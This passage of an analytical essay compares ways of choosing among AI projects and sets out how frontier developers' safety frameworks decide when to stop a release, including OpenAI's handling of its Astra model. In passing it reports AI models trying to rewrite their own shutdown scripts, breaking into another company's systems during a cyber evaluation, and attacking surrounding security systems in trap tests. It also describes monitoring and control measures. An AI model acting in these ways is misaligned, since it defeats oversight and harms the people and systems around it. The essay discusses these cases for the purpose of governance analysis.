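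In the last row, nurses who check vital signs every hour are slightly less likely than the AI to achieve the sepsis goal, but they do a tenth of the harm, so the goal's score rises from 1.2 to 3.2. The letters still rank first, so a hospital that can afford only one project would make the same choice as before and might conclude that it had missed nothing.

Once the hospital could take on two projects, ranking only the AI uses would lead to a worse choice. It would use AI for both the letters and sepsis and gain 4.6, but it would gain 6.6 if nurses did the sepsis checks instead. If it also refused every project worth less than 2, it would drop sepsis, because using AI there is worth only 1.2, and lose the 3.2 it could gain with nurses. Using both AI and nurses for sepsis is worse than using nurses alone. If the two succeed or fail independently and their harms add up, the chance of success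 rises to 0.8, but the net value falls from 3.2 to 2.3, because AI adds 2.1 in expected benefit and 3 in harm.

Comparing only the AI projects would also make the hospital too confident about the letters. Among those projects, the letters lead by 2.2, and sepsis would have to be worth almost 10.7, more than the cancer goal, to draw level. With the nurses included, the lead shrinks to 0.2, and sepsis would win if the hospital valued the letters at 3.7 instead of 4. A board that saw only the AI projects would have no reason to look closely at the value of 4.

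The original ranking by worth is still useful for deciding where to search for better means. Raising the chance of success by 0.1 adds 1.0 to the net value of catching the cancer but only 0.4 to that of the letters. If somebody found a way to catch the cancer with a 0.4 chance of success and no more harm than before, its net value would be 3.5, the highest of all. A hospital that looked only at current net values would have no reason to search for it.

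Both Lindblom and Richardson would distrust the numbers in the "worth" column. Lindblom would doubt that the hospital could have written them down before comparing the projects. Richardson (2000), in *The Stupidity of the Cost-Benefit Standard*, argues that people must be able to revise their aims as new information comes in if they are to deliberate intelligently, and that cost-benefit analysis therefore cannot serve as the general standard for public choices. An analyst could change the 7 to an 8 and run the sum again, but the reason for the change would have to come from outside the sum.

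### The proportionality test

Courts have a procedure that uses both orders of work. German courts developed it, and courts in much of Europe and beyond now apply versions of it when a public authority restricts someone's rights. It usually has four steps:

1. Legitimate aim. The court identifies what the authority wants to achieve and whether it is important enough to justify restricting a right at all.
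2. Suitability. The court checks that the measure actually helps to achieve the aim.
3. Necessity. The court considers whether a less intrusive measure would have done the job.
4. Balance. The court weighs the effect on people's rights against the benefit.

The court first considers the goal on its own, as Keeney would. It then considers the means, asking whether they are suitable and necessary. To judge necessity, it looks at alternatives, which the hospital in the example nearly overlooked. When it reaches the balancing step, the court reconsiders the goal in light of the means. Under the UK Supreme Court's test in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the importance of the aim counts only to the extent that the measure will contribute to it. In the example, the cancer goal would count for something like 1 rather than 10.

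The necessity step requires judgement. Under the *Bank Mellat* version, a less intrusive measure counts only if it does not unacceptably compromise the aim. The nurses' chance of success is 0.5 and the AI's is 0.6, so someone has to decide whether that gap is acceptable. An authority can also make every alternative look inadequate by describing its aim very precisely, for example as "to analyse every patient's record every minute", which nurses could not do.

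The English courts applied the test to live facial recognition in a case that Edward Bridges brought against South Wales Police. Police cameras scanned the faces of passers-by, and software compared them with a watchlist and almost immediately discarded the data of anyone who did not match. Bridges complained about the use of the system in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition in March 2018.

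Finding wanted people was clearly a legitimate aim, and Bridges's lawyers concentrated on necessity and balance. In 2019 the High Court found for the police. It noted that they had used the system openly and briefly, in a small area, to look for particular people. The first of the two occasions led to two arrests, and nobody was wrongly arrested on either.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the use had been unlawful, but for other reasons. The rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The police's data protection assessment was deficient, and they had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court agreed with the High Court on proportionality. Bridges had argued that the judges should count the intrusion on everyone whose face the cameras scanned. The court replied that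 a negligible effect on each person does not gain weight because many people experience it.

That last point is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic in the hospital example, where small harms to many patients would add up. The difference is partly explained by the court having to decide a claim about one man's rights. An organisation deciding whether to adopt a system isn't limited in that way and should count the harms to everyone affected.

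The case also shows that requiring a legitimate aim as the first step rules out little, because nearly any public authority can name one, even after buying the equipment. One of the failures that decided the appeal was that the police had not specified in advance whom they were looking for, or where. A court also judges necessity mainly against the alternatives the parties raise, so it may never consider one that neither side mentions. Data protection law in the EU and the UK requires organisations to assess the necessity and proportionality of high-risk processing before they start, which gives them a chance to find such alternatives while they can still choose them.

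### Tools in search of a goal

Debates about prediction include a more specific version of Keeney's complaint about starting from alternatives. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticise systems that use machine learning to predict an outcome for each person and base decisions about that person on the prediction. They object, among other things, that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision, and that organisations often cannot measure what they care about, so they predict something else that is in their data. For example, a court might want to predict who will commit a crime but have records only of who was arrested.

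In 2024, researchers at RAND, a US research institute, found some direct evidence that organisations start from the tool when they interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. The leading causes they named included misunderstanding which problem the project was meant to solve, and caring more about using the latest technology than about solving a real problem for users. Technical staff may be inclined to blame management, and the researchers were asking about failures, so the interviews show that organisations do this but not how often.

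Wisconsin uses a system that predicts which pupils will drop out, so that schools can help them. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined nearly a decade of data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. They found that the system sorted pupils accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but they could not rule out that it had no effect. They argued that a simpler approach, using only information about pupils' surroundings, such as their school and district, could direct help just as efficiently.

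Wisconsin's goal was good, and the state did not invent it to justify the software. But using individual predictions meant treating the goal as finding the right pupils, when much of the risk lay in the schools and districts themselves. This is a subtler form of the problem than buying a tool and then looking for a use for it. A written purpose would not have prevented it, but a list of alternatives might have.

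The criticism can go too far, because a new tool sometimes helps people notice a goal they already had good reason to pursue. Lindblom's car buyer did care about looks, though he noticed this only when he saw the cars. Doctors who had accepted paperwork as part of the job might realise how much their patients lose because of it only after seeing software draft a letter. General-purpose models make both the useful discovery and the mistake more likely, since a company can buy access to one with no particular goal in mind.

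### When each procedure is the better one

Ranking goals first makes most sense when someone involved stands to gain from a particular decision. A vendor demonstrating a product to a hospital shows its strengths and leaves out alternatives such as a nurse with a checklist. A hospital that has already written down its goals and its reasons for them is harder to steer. The same applies when the people who will bear the harm are absent from the decision, or when nobody could undo the harm afterwards, because Lindblom's method relies on later corrections that may not be made in these cases. Ranking goals first also suits organisations with a few settled aims, such as an air traffic service, where long experience has already tested those aims in the way Dewey expected trial and reflection to do.

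Considering goals and means together is better when people have little experience of the options. When they list their goals, they will leave out much of what they care about, as the participants in the Bond study did, and a firm ranking would preserve those omissions. Considering them together also helps when the chances of success differ widely between goals, as in the numerical example, and when people who disagree about principles need to act together. But it works well only if trials take few resources and are easy to reverse, and if somebody is looking out for the people affected.

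For most decisions about AI, I would combine the two approaches in a fixed sequence. The organisation first writes down its goals in rough order of importance, with the reasons for them, before it sees a demonstration. It then compares routes to each goal, including at least one that uses no AI. After that it may change the goals, but it records each change and the reason for it. For example, a hospital might change its goals because it learned that nurses already catch most cases, which someone without a stake in the tool could accept as a reason. If it changes them because the system turned out to be better at predicting length of stay, it still has to explain why length of stay matters.

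## Setting the risk level that stops a release

When an organisation compares routes to a goal, even the best one may be too dangerous to take. The organisation therefore also needs a risk acceptance criterion, a rule for how much risk it will tolerate. A hospital can base the rule on a stated purpose, for example by limiting how many cases of sepsis its tool may miss. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so the largest developers have based their rules on capability thresholds.

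### From a threat scenario to a signature

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the easiest text for tracing a threshold from the threat behind it to the final decision. The flaw-finding model is again the example, this time from the developer's side.

1. Threat scenario. The developer describes how the model could lead to severe harm, which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Here it might be a criminal group that breaks into power companies faster than they can repair their software. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the path to harm is plausible, tests can measure it, the harm would be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and nobody could cause it with older tools, such as those of 2021.
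2. Capability threshold. The developer works back from the scenario to what a model would have to be able to do. OpenAI has two levels. A model at High significantly increases a risk that already exists. A model at Critical opens a new route to severe harm that has no precedent.
3. Evaluation. OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks that it fixes beforehand, and may add expert attackers or laboratory studies. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. Even then it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.
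4. Safeguards. For each way the scenario could happen, the developer picks a safeguard and a way to measure how well it works. OpenAI treats malicious users separately from a misaligned model, meaning one that causes the harm on its own. Refusals, monitoring and restricted access work against malicious users. Limited permissions and close supervision of the model's actions work against a misaligned model.
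5. Residual risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.
6. Sign-off. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision.

Crossing a threshold therefore stops a release only if the safeguards are not good enough, so the decision depends almost entirely on the fifth step, for which OpenAI gives no number.

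Invented figures can show what a numerical limit would involve. Suppose that 20 groups a year would attempt the attack on power companies, that a quarter of them would succeed only with the model's help, and that the safeguards stop 95% of that quarter. The model then causes one successful attack every four years on average. If the safeguards stop only 90%, it causes one every two years. Nobody knows the first two figures with any confidence, which is a fair reason not to publish a limit of this kind. But a panel that approves a release has accepted some such rate, even if it hasn't written one down.

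### What stops a release at four companies

OpenAI rates a model's cyber capabilities High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers. OpenAI may not release such a model without adequate safeguards against misuse, or use it internally at large scale without safeguards against misalignment. The rating is Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

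The Safety Advisory Group cannot enforce either rule. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, may decide without it, and may reject its advice. The board can reverse the leadership's decisions.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. This version added a lower tier, "tracked capability levels", for significant risks that appear earlier. Alert thresholds are meant to warn Google before a model reaches a critical level. Once a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google may release it externally only if it judges that its protections have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. This condition does not apply to internal use or further development.

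Google allows itself more exceptions than OpenAI does. When it judges residual risk, it may consider whether rival models are as capable and less protected. It recommends a level of security for a model's weights, but it can go ahead without meeting that level if it judges that its security is adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models, or that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Google concedes that its assessments often involve subjective analysis.

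Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, four of them between February and May 2026, ending with version 3.3. Under the earlier versions, Anthropic had to adopt a higher standard of safeguards when a model reached a capability threshold. Most readers took this to imply a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 removed that implication, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it considers a pause appropriate, a freedom any company already has.

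Anthropic now publishes safety goals and Risk Reports in place of the old structure. The reports are supposed to quantify the risk across all its deployed models. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can request an external review of the reports, and the reviewers need its approval. This does not give the Trust a veto over a release.

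DeepSeek, the Chinese developer known for publishing its models' weights, issued its policy on 3 December 2026. DeepSeek ranks each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Inc. Russia describes the three levels:

- L1: the model is weaker than the strongest open models in that area. DeepSeek can publish the weights after its standard checks.
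- L2: it equals or beats the best open models but trails the best closed ones. Publication needs a further threat assessment and the approval of an internal ethics committee, and DeepSeek may publish in stages.
- L3: it equals or beats the best closed models in at least one of the areas. DeepSeek must show a sufficient safety margin. Otherwise it can delay publication, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities.

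The stop applies only to releasing the weights, and DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer the same model through its website or API. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) explains that DeepSeek will test models it is considering releasing for download with the protections of its online service switched off, because the downloaded files do not include them. About a week before the policy came out, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

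DeepSeek decides how large a safety margin has to be. A Bulgarian news report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, quotes the company as admitting that its red lines are based mainly on expert judgement.

| Company | What stops a release | Who can let it through |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At High, inadequate safeguards block release. At Critical, development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate ones. | The chief executive or a delegate. The board can reverse the decision. |
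| Google | At a misuse level, residual risk that Google considers unacceptable blocks external release. | Google's own governance bodies, which may count rivals' models. |
| Anthropic | Anthropic's own judgement. It no longer promises to pause without a significant lead. | Anthropic. A trust can call for outside review. |
| DeepSeek | At L3, the lack of a safety margin blocks publication of the weights but not online access. | DeepSeek. At L2 its ethics committee must approve. |

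None of the four companies needs an outsider's agreement. In practice, they differ in what their rules stop. On paper, OpenAI's Critical rule is the broadest, because it covers the development of a model that the company may never intend to sell.

### Astra crosses the Critical line

When OpenAI wrote that rule in April 2025, it had no model at the Critical level and expected to revise the framework before it had one. A possible Critical model came before the revision. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation.

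A separate event had already slowed the company down. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. Astra took no part in it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both developments as reasons for what it had stopped:

- It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
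- Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.
- A significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for OpenAI to move them into more secure environments. Safety and alignment work went to the front of the queue.

OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If a monitor raised a top-priority alert and staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that it was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

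The large training run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model and declared the model's safeguards sufficient for release. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that were disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user of a hardened operating system administrator rights.

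OpenAI sensibly took the cautious view, since a model that can do this to a modern browser can probably do it to many other systems. A strict reader could still say that a browser and an operating system are not the "many" critical systems the definition requires.

OpenAI was less strict about the consequence. The 2025 text seemed to require a halt to Astra's development, but OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. One defence is that until 1 September it had found only that it could not rule out Critical, so the rule did not yet apply. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which says that the company had in the past treated a model as over a threshold when it could not rule the threshold out. A better defence is that the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, and by 7 August it was already writing some.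 On that reading, OpenAI can lift the strictest rule in the four texts by writing a document that specifies adequate safeguards.

Some of the evidence on residual risk is good. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If attempts on Astra succeeded independently at the remaining 8.5% rate, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. The true figure should be lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has further layers of protection, including classifiers that check requests and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. OpenAI gave no estimate for all the layers together in that announcement.

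OpenAI also set traps to see whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, provided the model did not recognise the traps as tests.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the strongest cyber functions. OpenAI acknowledged that such limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

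In August, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's protections for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse once outsiders have the model. This staged approach better fits the events of the summer, when the harm came from a model that OpenAI had not released.

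### The acceptance determination in the EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. Providers can show that they meet these duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter contains the systemic risk acceptance determination, the closest thing in law to a stop rule for such models.

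The provider first identifies the systemic risks its model could pose. Next, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of a non-profit's comparison of AI companies, it sets clear and measurable thresholds of acceptability for each risk and explains how they guide its decisions. The thresholds are normally tiers of capability. The provider compares the model with these tiers, leaving a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards work less well than they seem to. It must then decide whether the risks are acceptable, both individually and together. If they are, it may go ahead with development, sale or use. If not, it must first reduce them, which can mean restricting the model, withholding it or taking it off the market.

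OpenAI applies the Code through its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework has three tiers for cyberattacks and defines the third in almost the same words as Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. It also commits to documenting why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification, so a later reviewer has something specific to check.

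The two OpenAI documents define harm differently. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI also uses to comply with a California law, includes any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. An attack that killed 200 people would count under that framework but fall below the *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold for severe harm.

Coverage of risks is also uneven. OpenAI considers its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor for it after release, while Google has a critical capability level for it. Most of OpenAI's tiers for loss of control are exploratory too.

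Like NIST's framework, the Code does not set how much risk is acceptable. It improves on a purely private policy by requiring the provider to explain to the Commission's AI Office what limit it chose and why. A company that reinterpreted its own rule while crossing a risk threshold, as OpenAI arguably did in August, would have to justify this to someone outside the company.

### How well the frameworks score

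*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. The median score is about 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among the 12 would score only 54%.

Low scores may be natural in a young field, since other industries have had decades of practice. The finding that the commitments are vague is more damaging, because an outsider cannot easily use them to predict what a company will do, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

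The study grades documents, so a careful company could score badly. Several of the documents, including Anthropic's and Google's, have changed since the study, and DeepSeek's did not yet exist. But the complaint about prediction fits Astra fairly well. Someone who had read OpenAI's framework closely in July 2026 could have predicted that tests would lead to a finding and then to stronger safeguards, but not whether training would continue.

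*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, covers 12 companies and identifies elements their policies share, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights and safeguards on deployment. Policies with the same elements can still differ in detail, and a company can have all of them without specifying what would make it stop a release.

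A company that makes precise commitments has to account for missing or changing them, as Anthropic did in 2024. In October of that year it reviewed its first year under its own policy and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that one set was not designed to establish the safety buffer the policy called for. Anthropic considered the added risk minimal. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, giving the plausible reason that this would avoid rushed tests of lower quality. If it had never published an interval, it would have had no delay to report or change to explain.

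Thresholds can also become harder to apply as models approach them. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model as an extra precaution, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

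### Absolute and marginal risk

None of these rules specifies what to measure the risk against. An absolute limit caps the model's total risk after safeguards, whatever else is on the market. A marginal limit caps only the risk that the release adds.

An absolute limit could block a new tool even if a free one already finds the same flaws. That would deprive defenders of the tool and hardly inconvenience attackers. For a single decision considered alone, marginal risk, the risk a release adds, is usually the right measure.

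This becomes a problem when many developers make such decisions one after another, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the risk from available models is 100, and every developer accepts a release if it is no more than 10% riskier than the riskiest model already out.

| Release | Increase over the previous level | Risk level | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
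| First | 10% | 110 | 10% |
| Second | 10% | 121 | 21% |
| Third | 10% | 133 | 33% |
| Fourth | 10% | 146 | 46% |
| Fifth | 10% | 161 | 61% |

Each developer has kept to the rule, but the risk has risen by 61% over five releases. The increases also grow, from 10 points for the first release to almost 15 for the fifth. A limit of 25% above the starting level would have stopped the third release.

Simultaneous releases create a different problem for the marginal measure. If five companies publish equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully claim that its own model added no danger, because the other four would have been available without it. By this measure, none of them is responsible for the danger, even though there would be no danger if all five had held back.

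A fixed baseline avoids this gradual increase. OpenAI rates a model High for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's later release can't change the comparison. Its High level for AI research is likewise based on what its researchers could do in 2024. But a fixed baseline can become too strict over time. By 2030, nearly every model may be well above the 2021 level, including weak ones whose release would add no risk.

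DeepSeek defines its risk levels relative to other models on the market, so a model that counts as L3 today could count as L1 in two years without becoming any safer, because rivals have published stronger ones. The scheme still gives some protection against the creeping increase, because an L1 model is by definition weaker than the best open model, and publishing it cannot raise the open baseline. In the example above, every release would reach at least L2 and need the ethics committee's approval. How much protection this gives depends on the committee and on whether the best closed models, which mark the boundary of L3, also keep improving.

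One could use both measures, with a marginal test for each release and a fixed ceiling on total risk. A single company can apply the marginal test, but it cannot keep total risk below the ceiling because most of that risk comes from others.

### The argument from rivals

Companies make the same point in defence of weaker commitments. Google writes in its framework that its safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. Anthropic used a stronger version of the argument to justify its February 2026 rewrite. It argued that the risk depends on what all developers do, so a careful developer that pauses alone could increase the risk. Less careful developers would take the lead, and the careful one would lose its influence over how the technology develops.

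OpenAI had written a narrower version into its 2025 framework. If a rival releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

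The requirement to stay above the rival sets a floor, so two companies that both followed it could not keep undercutting each other. But the floor is only as high as the least careful developer's standards. Google's version has no such floor. The condition about overall risk counts only added risk, so it gets easier to meet as others release more.

The argument proves less than the companies think. Any developer can use it, since most regard themselves as more careful than their rivals. If each of the three leading companies refuses to stop because it believes the other two won't, that belief becomes self-fulfilling.

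It also depends on how long the pause is and how large the lead. A developer that is six months ahead can pause for three months and still be first, while one that is a month ahead would end up two months behind. Anthropic's revised policy reflects this by taking into account whether a developer has a significant lead. Over the summer, OpenAI stopped parts of its training for two weeks and its largest run for longer. It complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but still released Astra at the start of September. This suggests that a company can spend a few weeks on safeguards without losing its position, though it says little about the effect of a year's pause.

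The argument from rivals applies mainly to misuse, where one model can substitute for another. A criminal who cannot use one company's model may turn to a competitor's, so one company's refusal prevents little. But when OpenAI's agents accidentally broke into Hugging Face, no competitor's model was about to do the same in their place. If two companies each run a model that may escape its test environment, the risks add up, and either company can remove its own share by stopping. So even a developer that accepts the argument when it comes to misuse has no good reason to relax its rules on internal testing and control.

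One argument in Anthropic's favour is that a promise a company would break under pressure is worth little and misleads governments that rely on it. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, gave a mixed verdict on the rewrite. Outsiders gained Risk Reports and a route to external review, but lost the one commitment that would have required a sacrifice from Anthropic.

A promise that binds all the leading developers would directly answer the argument from rivals. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI proposed one on 30 November 2026. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. They would first have to show that they can monitor their systems' behaviour well enough.

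OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, which it considers the closest thing to an IQ test for models. Perplexity is easy to compare between companies, but it is a poor guide to any particular threat scenario. A developer could train a model of modest general ability to be very good at breaking into computers. DeepSeek's policy deals with this case by comparing models area by area. Developers who share a threshold would need to do the same and agree on who runs the tests.

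## Weighing benefits against risks

Even if every developer used the same risk threshold, it would only rule out releases that are too dangerous. Developers would still have to decide whether safer ones are worth making. A developer that considered only risk would treat two models with the same residual risk alike, even if one could help thousands of companies repair their software and the other would be useful to hardly anyone.

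### The break-even probability

The basic rule is to release a system if the benefit it adds exceeds the probability of harm it adds, multiplied by the size of that harm. Only what the release changes counts, so a service that customers can already get elsewhere adds little benefit, and a danger that already exists adds little risk.

The break-even probability is the highest added probability of harm at which releasing a model is still worthwhile. It equals the added benefit divided by the size of the harm. In an invented example, the flaw-finding model would be worth $2 billion a year to its users after all costs.

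| Size of the harm | Break-even probability per year | Equivalent to one event in |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 0.4% | 250 years |
| $1 trillion | 0.2% | 500 years |
| $10 trillion | 0.02% | 5,000 years |

The first row is roughly what OpenAI means by severe harm, and the last is closer to the cost of a bad pandemic. The model is the same in every row, but the tolerable probability falls by a factor of 20 because the analyst assumes a worse outcome.

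For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts to estimate the chance, in a given year, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If AI companies also protected their models and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen orders, it fell to 0.4%.

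US agencies value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million each, 100,000 deaths amount to a loss of $1 trillion, so a $2 billion benefit outweighs the risk only if the release raises the annual probability of those deaths by less than 0.2 percentage points. The experts estimated that AI adds 1.2 points without the protections, an expected loss of $12 billion a year, or six times the benefit. With the protections, they estimated that it adds 0.1 points, an expected loss of $1 billion, which is low enough to justify release. The decision therefore depends on whether the protections are in place, which depends partly on DNA suppliers, whom the developer does not control.

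Estimates of extinction risk differ even more. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports a forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. Spread evenly over the years, these are about 0.04% a year, above the 0.02% line, and 0.005% a year, below it. The comparison is loose, because $10 trillion greatly understates the harm of extinction and the forecasts cover all AI rather than one release.

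Even the method of combining the two estimates can change the decision. Their ordinary average is about 0.022% a year, just over the limit, so the release fails. Their geometric mean, which gives less weight to the higher figure, is about 0.014%, so the release passes.

### How well anyone measures the benefits

The $2 billion in this example is also a guess, and developers put much less work into estimating benefits than into testing for danger. Ziosi and colleagues find that cost-benefit analysis is largely untested for the most capable AI models.

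Developers usually report benefits as test scores. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it claimed that the model scored 5.2 points more than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on a benchmark of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers were less impressed. They praised the model for spotting problems that others had missed, but complained that it got stuck in loops and abandoned assignments. One project reportedly performed worse after days of attempted improvements. An OpenAI employee replied that some reviewers had missed substantial changes made in the last few days before launch. Neither the score nor the complaints give an analyst a measure of benefit to weigh against the risks.

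*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. Whether they could use AI was decided at random for each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

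Much better tools have since replaced the ones they used. METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested that AI made programmers faster, but the estimate was unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. The gap between what programmers believed and what was measured is still a reason for caution about customers' own reports, which are among the easiest evidence of benefit for a developer to collect.

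In a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the benefit of generative AI by asking Americans how much they would want to be paid to give it up for a month. The average was $98, which comes to about $97 billion a year across some 82 million regular users. The method captures value that never appears in company accounts, but it relies on people judging their own gains, which the programmers in METR's trial did badly.

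The $97 billion figure covers all generative AI in the United States, while the $2 billion was for one model. The epidemic forecast also covered AI in general, so it was unfair to compare its $12 billion expected loss with one model's benefits. The $97 billion benefit far exceeds that loss, even without protections, but this comparison is too generous to AI. Most people who use AI for letters and homework would lose nothing if it could not solve problems in a virology laboratory. We should count only the benefit that the dangerous ability itself adds, chiefly to research on vaccines and drugs, and there is no reliable figure for that. Whatever that benefit is, protections that remove $11 billion of expected harm are worth having if they cost less than $11 billion.

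### Procedures that go beyond the sum

*Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs a drug's benefits against its risks. Reviewers consider the condition the drug treats, the current treatment options, the drug's benefits, and its risks along with ways to manage them. For each, they set out the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. They then make an overall judgement without using fixed numerical weights. For medical devices, which can include software, the FDA also considers how long a benefit lasts, what harm a false result could do and how much risk patients would accept.

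A reviewer of the hospital's sepsis tool would first consider that sepsis kills quickly, which justifies accepting some risk. The alternatives would include nurses' hourly checks. The benefit would have to be a gain for patients, such as earlier treatment, and the main risk would be missed cases.

The FDA's procedure has two advantages over the sum. Reviewers reject a drug that does nothing, however safe it is, and they always compare a drug with existing treatments. The procedure is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, though a developer could still use it for the model's main uses.

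British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal interpreted this phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after the side of a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The mine owner has to compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may stop only when these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner must prove that this point has been reached.

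Suppose the flaw-finding model adds a 0.3% yearly chance of a $500 billion attack. The expected loss is $1.5 billion a year, less than the $2 billion benefit, so on this comparison the model should be released. A safeguard would cut the chance to 0.1%, preventing $1 billion of expected harm a year, but would cost $1.2 billion, mostly by blocking legitimate work. Although the safeguard costs more than the harm it prevents, the British rule requires the developer to adopt it, because a cost of 1.2 times the harm avoided is not grossly disproportionate.

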